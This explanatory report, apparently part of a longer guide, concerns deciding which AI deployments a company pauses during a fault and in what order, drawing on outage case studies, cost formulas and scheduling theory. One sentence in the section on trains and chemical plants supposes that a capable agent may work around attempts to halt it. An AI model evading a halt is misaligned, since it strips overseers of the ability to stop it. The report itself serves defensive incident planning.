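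People share no software with any of the models, so they are the most independent fallback for a fault of this kind, though they may be out of practice.

For everyday errors, how strongly two models' failures are correlated depends on which models they are. In the programming study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where zero means independence. An older Claude model and a DeepSeek coding model scored 2.40, even though they also came from different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats different suppliers as weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring it, and again whenever a supplier updates a model.

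The health-care company could do this with 1,000 past clinical notes before an incident happens. Suppose M1 summarises 50 of them wrongly and M2 summarises 40 wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about 2 notes (50 × 40 ÷ 1,000). If both fail on 20, M2 is wrong on 40% of the notes M1 gets wrong, compared with 4% of all notes. M2 might still be a reasonable fallback for the summariser, but the company should not rely on it to catch M1's mistakes.

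## What a pause costs

If the company pauses the clinical note summariser, doctors will have to read full patient records themselves, and some of them will miss things that a summary would have shown. Such mistakes are one of five kinds of cost that a pause can bring:

- lost service: work that nobody does during the pause
- harm from the fallback: mistakes by whatever does the work instead
- danger in stopping: damage from halting a task partway through
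- work pushed elsewhere: extra load on other systems and staff
- restarting: clearing the backlog, checking for errors and bringing the deployment back

Stopping and restarting each cost something once per pause, while the other costs continue every hour. The duty officer can put them on the same scale by spreading the one-off costs over the expected length of the pause:

pause cost = lost service + harm from the fallback + work pushed elsewhere + (cost of stopping + cost of restarting) ÷ expected hours paused

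Suppose that stopping and restarting the payments agent costs $12,000, mostly for accountants to work out which payments went through, and that a pause costs another $12,000 for each hour it lasts. A one-hour pause then costs $24,000, while a four-hour pause averages $15,000 an hour. Resuming too early and having to pause again adds a second $12,000 for stopping and restarting, so two one-hour pauses would cost $48,000, compared with $36,000 for a single two-hour pause.

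### Escalators, chemical plants and trains

Perez compares an escalator, a chemical plant and a railway to explain why stopping something can be unsafe. An escalator can simply halt, anyone nearby can see the danger, and pressing the stop button usually makes people safer. But a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet, so in non-emergencies operators may use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually.

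Trained operators must shut down a chemical plant in sequence, following a written procedure, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Perez sees a similar problem in AI agents, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. If someone stops the payments agent after it has sent a batch to the bank but before it has recorded the payments, the fallback may pay the same invoices again. The Next Web (2026) notes that users lose a conversation when a chatbot goes down, whereas losing an agent in the middle of a task disrupts all the work it was managing.

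A halted train puts others at risk because the train behind may run into it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. The people affected also need to know what is happening. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled train at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

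Pausing a system can also create a danger that appears later. In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The duty officer should therefore ask whether anything outside a deployment's main job depends on it. The warehouse router might also tell staff when to move medicine into cold storage.

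The six deployments fit roughly into this scheme, though some have features of more than one kind.

| Deployment | Most like | What an abrupt stop could do | Safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Escalator | Interrupt a few searches | Switch it off |
| Clinical note summariser | Escalator | Leave a doctor with half a summary that looks complete | Switch it off and delete unfinished summaries |
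| Payments agent | Chemical plant | Leave payments sent but unrecorded | Block new payments, then check the rest against the bank's records |
| Coding agent | Chemical plant | Leave a database half converted to a new format | Remove its access, then have an engineer finish or undo the change |
| Customer chat | Train | Send many customers to the phone line at once | Add phone staff, refuse new chats and hand over open ones |
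| Warehouse router | Train | Block the loading bays while trucks keep arriving | Hold incoming trucks, then direct goods by hand |

People or simple, well-tested software should close any unfinished work, because letting a misbehaving agent do it gives the agent more time to do damage. If the coding agent is deleting files, it is better to cut off its access at once and repair a half-finished change later. Perez treats stopping agentic AI as a fourth kind of stop, partly because a capable agent may work around attempts to halt it.

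### Waymo's stalled cars

The railway problem arose in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025) and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request remote confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

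More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The 1,500 may count some cars more than once, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. Three of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews on two call-outs, one of them to the substation fire.

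Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. One car can reasonably wait for a person to respond, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block city streets. An organisation whose agents stop and ask for approval when unsure could have the same problem. If each approval takes two minutes, one person can handle 30 an hour. A fault that produced 100 requests an hour would leave 70 tasks waiting after the first hour, including some that were safe.

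As the outage went on, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. The company says this kept them from adding to the congestion. That seems plausible, but the streets were already jammed, and the published figures do not separate the delays Waymo caused from those caused by the power cut. Waymo also declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or what its ratio of remote operators to cars was. The case is good evidence that stationary vehicles can obstruct emergency services, but it cannot be used to estimate how much harm a typical stalled car does. Many of the cars had stalled before Waymo decided to pause the service, so a planned pause might have gone better.

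### When people take over

Hospitals lost much of their software on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effects from outside, using scans of hospitals' internet addresses that they were already running every three hours to detect cyberattacks. They counted a hospital as disrupted when far fewer addresses than usual responded. They also tested the connections that other programs use to reach patients' records.

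The researchers detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. They identified 1,098 affected services, of which 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. About 58% of the disruptions they timed with the address scans ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. Recovery was slow partly because staff had to repair each affected computer by hand.

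The timing makes the update the likely cause of most of these failures. The connections to patients' records had 128 outages that day, compared with an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks. But the study scanned systems from outside the hospitals, so it could not show whether doctors inside could still use them, and it did not measure errors, injuries or deaths. Most hospitals in its sample also used records software from one company, Epic. For a responder, the study is most useful as evidence of how many services one failure can disrupt and how uneven the recovery can be. A planned pause of a single deployment should be much less disruptive than a crash without warning.

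The people who take over when an AI system is paused may also do the work less well than they did before it arrived. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

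The drop is unlikely to be chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was not randomized, so the patients may have differed between periods, or detection may already have been falling. Three months on each side is also too short to rule out a seasonal effect. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

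A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and its measure of detection differed from the Polish study's.

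The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Doctors on the first morning of a pause are more like the Polish doctors, because they were relying on AI the day before. Neither study involved language models or written notes, so the percentages do not apply to the summariser. The company could get its own figure by having a few doctors work without summaries one day a month and checking what they miss, which would also keep those doctors in practice.

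### Overloading something else

When one system stops, its users often move to another. Suppose a company pauses its customer chat, which 200 people use each hour, and half of them phone instead. If each call takes six minutes, the company will need at least ten more people answering phones. If it doesn't have them, people calling about something urgent will wait behind people asking about their bills.

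Taking one computer offline can also overload the others. In an incident described by OpenAI, a cloud provider took one copy of a database offline for routine maintenance, and traffic shifted to the remaining copies that ChatGPT used for logins and sessions. The sudden load slowed them down and requests began to fail. OpenAI's own services then added to the load by repeatedly retrying the failed requests. If three copies each ran at 70% of capacity and one stopped, the other two would need to run at 105%.

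Confirmed cases of one AI company's outage overloading another company's service are harder to find. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* reported that during a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, the search service Perplexity displayed an over-capacity message because of a surge in requests, and Claude also failed. Users looking for a replacement may have caused the surge, but nobody seems to have traced where the requests came from. In 2026 Claude failed under what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand". Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* links that demand partly to ChatGPT users trying other services, though not because ChatGPT was down.

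Several AI services failed on 3 September 2026 in an order that users fleeing one service for another might produce, but no company linked the failures. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude and Grok began having trouble within minutes of each other and that ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had caused the ChatGPT outage.

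Whatever the cause, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems during the same 93 minutes, so switching between them might not have helped. The health-care company should include some extra load in its estimates, but it has no good basis for assuming that pausing one deployment will bring down another company's service, and its own phone line is a more immediate concern.

### Pause costs for the six deployments

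The estimates for the example fleet are for pausing one deployment at a time, for four hours during the working day. Like the harm rates, all the figures are invented.

| Deployment | Lost service | Harm from the fallback | Work pushed elsewhere | Stopping and restarting | Pause cost ($ thousand an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse router | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Payments agent | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
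| Clinical note summariser | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Customer chat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Internal search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The router is the most expensive to pause because goods keep arriving. Staff working by hand can direct 40 of the usual 60 consignments an hour. Each of the other 20 costs $450 in late deliveries and idle trucks, so the pause costs $9,000 an hour. Pausing the coding agent costs little because most software changes can wait until the afternoon.

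The cost of pausing the summariser is the least certain. The table is based on the assumption that, without summaries, doctors would miss something important in one extra case in 1,000. At 20 cases an hour, and with the same injury risk and value per injury as in the summariser's harm rate, that comes to $5,000 an hour. If rushed doctors missed something in one extra case in 100, it would be $50,000 an hour, and the total pause cost would be $55,000 an hour. That is more than the harm the summariser would do if it had the fault, which is $50,000 an hour.

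A critical deployment can therefore be dangerous both to leave running and to turn off. People rely on the summariser for decisions that affect patients, so wrong or missing summaries can hurt someone. The officer can't decide whether to pause it from its criticality alone, and needs to compare how often the faulty summariser would mislead doctors with how often they would make mistakes without it. With a good fallback, pausing an important deployment can do fairly little harm.

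The harm from a pause also changes with time. Suppliers may tolerate a late payment for an afternoon but stop deliveries after a week, and pausing a summariser overnight does almost no harm if nobody uses it then. Some harm outlasts the pause. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, the number of permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill itself may have contributed.

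The six figures add up to $57,000 an hour for pausing the whole fleet, but the true cost would probably be higher because the fallbacks need some of the same people. Clinic receptionists cannot easily answer calls from chat customers while fetching records for doctors who have no summaries.

### Pausing only part of a service

A company that cannot stop a service for only some users may have to stop it for all of them, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Three days after the models' release, the US ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

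Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a gradual return. The government approved access to Mythos for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. It returned with a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some users still had a worse service after the pause ended.

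Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of what the withdrawal cost. Many of the models' users were presumably foreign nationals, so even a stop limited to them would have affected a lot of people. The benefit is disputed. In Anthropic's tests, older models could find the same software flaws, which would mean withdrawing the new ones prevented little harm, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

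The health-care company might do better by pausing only chat's answers about medicines. Suppose these make up 15% of the questions but 90% of the expected harm. If the cost of a pause is proportional to the number of questions paused, this partial pause costs $1,200 an hour instead of $8,000. If chat has the fault, the partial pause still avoids $9,000 of the $10,000 an hour in harm. The company could also let the coding agent suggest changes but not make them, or require an accountant's approval only for large payments.

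Engineers have to build and test these controls before an incident, and the controls can't depend on the component suspected of being faulty. For example, if the filter that recognises questions about medicines receives them through the new tool connector, a faulty connector could let some questions past the filter.

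## Working out the order

The duty officer now has three estimates for each deployment: the probability p that it has the fault, its harm rate h and its pause cost c. Leaving it running does an average of p × h in harm an hour, compared with c for pausing it. Pausing is therefore better when p × h is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c ÷ h, which is called the break-even probability.

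The payments and coding agents are visibly misbehaving, so the officer sets p to 1 for both.

| Deployment | p | h ($ thousand an hour) | c ($ thousand an hour) | Break-even probability | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 1 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Clinical note summariser | 0.39 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Payments agent | 1 | 40 | 15 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Customer chat | 0.20 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | No |
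| Internal search | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
| Warehouse router | 0.41 | 12 | 20 | 1.67 | No |

The company should pause the summariser, even though it seems to be working properly and probably is. The router is more likely to have the fault, but the company should keep it running because a few misdirected consignments cost less than trucks queuing outside the warehouse. The router's break-even probability is therefore above 1, so pausing it would lose money even if it were certainly faulty.

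Fully pausing customer chat would cost more than it would be expected to save, but a narrower pause might be worthwhile. Blocking only chat's answers about medicines would cost $1,200 an hour and prevent $9,000 of the harm, so the break-even probability is 0.13. The probability for chat is 0.20, so the company should block those answers if it has a suitable filter ready. The expected gain is only about $600 an hour.

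### The same rule in medicine and law

Doctors face this choice when they must treat a patient without a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of cancer before they begin. The coding agent resembles the malaria case, and customer chat resembles the chemotherapy case.

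Pauker and Kassirer put this reasoning into a formula in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For a pause, B is the h − c gained by pausing a faulty deployment and H is the c lost by pausing a healthy one, so the threshold is again c ÷ h.

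Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against using the model when the definition of the disease includes the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The calculation then counts the event twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. They recommend taking the disease as certain and asking only whether the risk of the event justifies treatment. The officer does much the same for the two failing agents. The officer already knows from their errors that something is wrong, and so only has to decide whether further errors would do more harm than a pause.

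Judges have a version of this rule for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that stop someone from doing something until a trial settles who is right. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should grant one if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the probability that the plaintiff will win, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it. If Hp is h − c and Hd is c, this also reduces to p × h > c.

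*Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls the formula "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner himself wrote that the factors usually cannot be quantified, and he did not quantify them in that case. The distributor seeking the court order held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold surgical staplers, but he concluded only that its threatened loss was probably substantial.

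The health-care company is in a better position than a judge, because it knows its own payments and can reverse its decision the same afternoon. The formula also shows which estimates are worth arguing about, and here only the decision to pause the summariser depends on numbers open to dispute. At the bottom of its plausible range, the payments agent's harm rate is $20,000 an hour, still more than the $15,000 a pause costs. The coding agent's lowest figure is $7,500, well above the $3,000 cost of pausing it.

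### Watching the other three

Chat, search and the router should keep running under closer watch, and the officer should decide in advance what would justify pausing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations using agents set intervention thresholds that suit their operations and are proportionate to the severity of the anomaly. For chat, one confirmed case of the fault would be enough to justify a pause, because it would raise p to 1, above the break-even probability of 0.80.

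Watching chat and the router also helps with the diagnosis. If either starts to fail and only one component is at fault, model M1 is not the cause, and doctors can start receiving summaries again. Staff should therefore check the router's output closely, even though nothing they find would justify pausing it.

Close monitoring takes money and staff time, and it needs a stated limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Such a policy depends on the organisation's ability to notice when its safeguards fail.

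### Which to stop first

Suppose one team has to carry out all three pauses. Cutting off the coding agent's access takes five minutes. Switching off the summariser, deleting unfinished summaries and telling the clinics takes 20. Blocking new payments and checking the rest with the bank takes 30.

Until the team has paused a deployment, the company loses p × h − c for every hour of delay. That is $27,000 for the coding agent, $25,000 for the payments agent and about $9,700 for the summariser, using its unrounded probability of 0.393. The team should start with the deployment that has the highest loss per hour for each minute of stop time:

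priority = (p × h − c) ÷ stop time

| Order | Deployment | Loss per hour of delay | Stop time | Priority | Paused after | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding agent | $27,000 | 5 min | 5,400 | 5 min | $2,250 |
| 2 | Payments agent | $25,000 | 30 min | 833 | 35 min | $14,580 |
| 3 | Clinical note summariser | $9,700 | 20 min | 484 | 55 min | $8,870 |

Delay costs about $25,700 in total. If the team instead began with the highest harm rate, it would pause the summariser, then the payments agent, then the coding agent, and delay would cost about $48,800. That is the most expensive of the six possible orders, because the coding agent would run for 55 minutes when the team could have stopped it in five.

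This is Smith's rule, which Skutella dates to 1956 in *Schwiegelshohn's Proof of the Kawaguchi-Kyan Bound*. Smith was scheduling jobs on a machine, where each job has a duration and a penalty for every hour it stays unfinished. Ayalon and Cohen (2026) give a proof in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that only requires comparing jobs next to each other in the order.

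Take any two deployments, A and B, that are next to each other in the order. Swapping them does not affect the others, because the pair takes the same total time either way. If A goes first, B waits for A's stop time, which costs B's hourly loss × A's stop time. If B goes first, the cost is A's hourly loss × B's stop time. Going first is therefore cheaper for A when

A's hourly loss ÷ A's stop time > B's hourly loss ÷ B's stop time

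Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the cost. Repeating such swaps leads to Smith's order, so no other order can be cheaper. In the example, pausing the payments agent first delays the summariser's pause by 30 minutes, which costs about $4,800, while pausing the summariser first delays the payments agent's pause by 20 minutes, which costs about $8,300.

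The team also gains nothing by leaving one pause half finished to start another. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) gives this as a general result for a single machine, though it assumes that every job is known at the start. If a fourth deployment began to fail while the team was checking payments with the bank, the team would have to compare it with the payments agent, counting only the time still needed to finish pausing that agent.

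The calculation simplifies the pause costs by spreading some one-off expenses of stopping and restarting over four hours, even though a later start does not avoid them. Treating these expenses separately raises the cost of delay from $25,700 to $28,400 but does not change the order. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends Smith's rule to some costs that change over time, but with three deployments the officer can compare all six orders instead.

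### What a test is worth

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result is likely to change how doctors manage the patient. The company can use the same standard to choose which tests to run during the pauses.

To test platform P2, the company could send a small share of new invoices to a copy of the payments agent on P1, with model M1 and the new connector unchanged. An accountant would approve each payment before it was sent. If the errors stopped, the cause would be P2. If they continued, the cause would be M1 or the connector.

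There is a 0.41 chance that P2 is the cause. If it is, the summariser, which runs on P1, does not have the fault and can resume, saving $10,000 an hour. The expected saving is 0.41 × $10,000, or $4,100, for each hour that the pause would otherwise have lasted. If the result arrives four hours before engineers would have found the cause, the test is worth about $16,400, less the accountant's time. No other decision depends on the result, because the router should keep running even if P2 is at fault, and clearing P2 would raise chat's probability only to 0.33.

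Testing M1 would be worth more. There is a 0.61 chance that M1 is not the cause, and clearing it would let the summariser resume, so the expected saving is $6,100 an hour. But the test is harder to interpret, because replacing M1 with M2 in the payments agent changes its behaviour in many other ways, whereas moving the agent to another platform should change very little.

These figures assume that each test gives a clear answer. If the fault instead spoils one payment in 50, an agent that still had it would get through 60 payments without an error about 30% of the time. After 60 clean payments on P1, the probability that the summariser has the fault would fall only to 0.20, its break-even probability, so the test would be worth nothing so far. After 150 clean payments, the probability would be 0.04. A test planned at that length is worth about $3,400 for each remaining hour. A short test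 can be worse than no test if a clean result persuades the company to resume too early.

### Simpler rules

Few responders will calculate ratios in the first ten minutes of an incident, and simpler rules have real advantages.

The case for pausing the most critical deployment first is that a company can draw up the list in advance, when people have time to think. The list needs no probabilities, and the company can defend it afterwards to patients and regulators. It also reflects a reasonable belief that an injury is worse than a financial loss, whatever monetary value is assigned to the injury. In the example, following this rule means pausing the summariser first, which leads to the expensive order.

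Valuing injuries more highly does not easily justify the rule. If the company values a serious injury at $5 million, the summariser comes last. Above about $7.4 million, it moves ahead of the payments agent. It should go ahead of the coding agent only above about $38 million, because stopping the coding agent first delays the summariser by just five minutes. Even someone who cares most about patients should usually let the team stop the coding agent first.

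One reason to start with the widest reach is that an engineer can look up what an agent's credentials allow, whereas the harm from each error is partly a guess. Another is that an agent with wide access may destroy the backups and logs that the team needs for the rest of the response. If reach means what the credentials allow, the coding agent comes first, then the payments agent, then the summariser, which is the same as Smith's order. Reach could also mean the number of people served, but that would put customer chat first, which the team should not pause at all.

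Starting with the deployment that is cheapest to pause limits the damage from a mistaken pause, and the company can estimate pause costs before a malfunction occurs. For the three deployments worth pausing, this rule gives the order coding agent, summariser, payments agent. Delay then costs about $29,200, only $3,500 more than with the best order. But the rule does not determine when to stop pausing. Applied to the whole fleet, it starts with internal search. If pausing that took five minutes, the delay to the three important pauses would cost about $5,100.

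Microsoft has tested simple rules on a related problem, ranking the security incidents waiting for an analyst. In *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) asked security experts to choose the most urgent incidents in the queues of 1,000 organisations, then measured how many of each rule's top ten matched the experts' choices.

| Rule | Top ten that matched |
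|---|---|
| Random order | 9.5% |
| Order of time | 13.7% |
| Most alerts first | 46.7% |
| Highest severity first | 52.1% |
| Microsoft's combined score | 92.8% |

Ranking by severity was far better than no ranking, but it missed much of what the experts considered urgent. Freitas and colleagues attribute this to coarse severity categories that different products apply inconsistently. Their combined score gives more weight to rare evidence and less to repeated alerts, and it adjusts for what researchers know about each signal. The experts did not see any of the rankings, which makes the comparison fairer. However, they were judging what to investigate first, and nobody measured the harm avoided. The gap between the two rankings was also smaller among incidents already marked as serious, where their top tens overlapped by about 80%.

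Analysts kept the default order in 97.4% of the sessions the study examined. A company that writes a default pause order should expect its staff to follow it even when it is wrong.

The remaining alternative is to stop everything at once. This needs no diagnosis, leaves no possibly faulty system running and avoids arguments about whose system goes first. It is most attractive when stops are fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out the company's 35-second halts and is connected to every research workload that runs a model. With a similar system, delay would cost the health-care company about $650.

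But a switch that stops selected deployments would stop the three that need pausing just as quickly, without interrupting the others. If the company's only fast control stops all six, the company should compare the delay avoided with the cost of interrupting chat, search and the router. Stopping and restarting those three costs $20,000 however short the pause, and each hour they stay paused costs about $17,000 more than the harm it prevents. Stopping everything is therefore cheaper than pausing only the deployments that need it, one at a time, only if the company can restore chat, search and the router within about 27 minutes.

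### Wrong estimates

Errors in estimated stop times do limited damage. Ayalon and Cohen prove that if each job takes between one and α times as long as estimated, the total weighted delay under Smith's order is at most √α times that of the best possible order. If some pauses take four times as long as expected and others are on time, the delay is therefore at most twice that of the best order. No deterministic rule using the same estimates can guarantee a lower ratio.

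The usual loss is much smaller than this limit. If the payments agent took 60 minutes to pause instead of 30, the summariser should have been paused first. Keeping the original order would cost about $1,300 (3%) more than the best order.

The same limit applies to errors in the hourly losses, because loss and stop time affect the total symmetrically. But these errors can be large, because the hourly loss is the difference between two estimates, and a modest error in either can change it severalfold. If the summariser's probability were 0.22 instead of 0.39, its hourly loss would drop from $9,700 to $1,000. If there is an even chance that a fault in M1 would not affect summaries, the probability is 0.19 and pausing the summariser costs more than it saves. The same is true if the harm rate is below about $25,000 an hour, or if rushed doctors make many more mistakes than expected.

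The officer can act before settling this. The coding agent comes first even if the summariser is certain to have the fault, so the team can start on it immediately. The payments agent comes next unless the probability that the summariser has the fault rises above 0.53. The officer therefore has up to 35 minutes to improve the least certain estimate before anyone has to act on it.

Adding a second team reduces the cost of delay from $25,700 to $18,800, with one team pausing the coding agent and then the summariser while the other deals with payments. A third team saves only another $800. These figures assume that the teams do not need the same person, such as the only administrator who can revoke credentials. *Faster Minimization of Total Weighted Completion Time on Parallel Machines* (2025) notes that each team's own list should still follow Smith's order. Dividing the deployments between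 teams is harder. If each team takes the next deployment on a shared list when it becomes free, the cost can be up to about 21% higher than with the best division, even when every estimate is correct.

### Rare, extreme losses

Without the small risk of destroying a database, the coding agent's harm rate would be only $5,000 an hour. Pausing the agent would still be worthwhile, but it would drop from first to last in the pause order.

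The officer should pause the agent first anyway, unless someone can quickly confirm what its credentials allow. Pausing it first would cost about $1,200 if there is no danger, while pausing it last would cost about $19,600 if the danger is real.

More speculative losses are harder to handle. Suppose someone suggests that a faulty internal search could expose every patient's records, at a cost of $1 billion. Given a 0.02 probability that search has the fault, pausing it is worthwhile only if a faulty search has at least a one-in-20,000 chance of exposing the records each hour. If the chance is one in a million, search should keep running. Nobody is likely to know which figure is closer to the truth.

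Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every solution to this problem has a serious drawback. They call a rule that multiplies probabilities by unlimited stakes "reckless", because it lets a large enough prize outweigh any certain gain, however unlikely the prize is. Applied to losses, such a rule lets anyone force a pause by imagining a big enough disaster. A rule that avoids this may be "timid", and refuse to accept a tiny extra risk for an enormous improvement. A rule that is neither reckless nor timid must allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

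### Harms that no ratio should override

Some harms may justify a pause regardless of the benefits lost. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make this case in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing to win it back. Repetition also turns small risks into large ones. Someone who accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. They argue that permanent harm is effectively infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.

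Taleb and colleagues intend this for the very few cases where the harm would be irreversible and spread through a whole system, as with human extinction. For local harm, they consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis appropriate. None of the six deployments would qualify. Losing every database might bankrupt the health-care company, but other clinics would keep operating. An agent that could disable a national power grid or help someone make a pathogen would be much more likely to qualify.

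OpenAI has applied a categorical rule of roughly this kind. Fortune reports that the company judged its unreleased Astra model to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pause development at that level. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI used ordinary judgement about usefulness, rather than an absolute rule, to decide what to resume first, and it started by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments.

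A company that adopts such a priority can no longer weigh other considerations against it. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines a rule that always chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers other costs only to break ties. He imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown. Its experts agree that without one, the number of patients needing intensive care will stay just below the level the government has defined as catastrophic. An unreliable expert then predicts one more patient, which would be enough to reach that level. Because he might be right, no economic benefit can justify staying open under the rule. Making the threshold vague does not help, because the rule may then rank the options in a cycle or forbid all of them.

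Stefánsson accepts that the rule may still work better in practice than a calculation based on invented probabilities. The rule's defenders, Bartha, DesRoches and Steel, make this argument, and it is a good one for an emergency in which nobody can estimate anything. It is much weaker when usable estimates exist, as they do for most of the company's fleet.

If the company declared that any chance of a serious injury overrides cost, it would have to pause all six deployments, which would cost about $22,000 an hour more than following the break-even rule. The policy might also have the opposite of its intended effect, because the company would have to keep a suspect summariser in use if doctors made enough extra mistakes without summaries.

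Without a minimum probability, the priority would apply to nearly everything, and if it required certainty it would apply to almost nothing. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) shows that a minimum between these extremes fails when separate risks add up. Suppose the company pauses any deployment with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two deployments with independent chances of 0.8% would both keep running, even though their combined chance of causing one is almost 1.6%, which is above the limit. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

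A company that wants such a priority can avoid the worst of this by deciding in advance on one limit for the whole fleet and the few catastrophes it covers. It should also check whether the fallback could cause the same catastrophe, because a pause would then only replace one such risk with another. The company should pause the deployments covered by the priority first, and it can use Smith's rule to order the rest.

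## How widely to pause: evidence from aircraft groundings and product recalls

The plan to pause the coding agent, the payments agent and the note summariser falls between two common responses to an unexplained failure. One is to stop everything that might share the fault, then release each deployment once someone has cleared it. At the health-care company, that would mean pausing every deployment except internal search. The other is to stop only what the evidence implicates, which here would mean the two failing agents.

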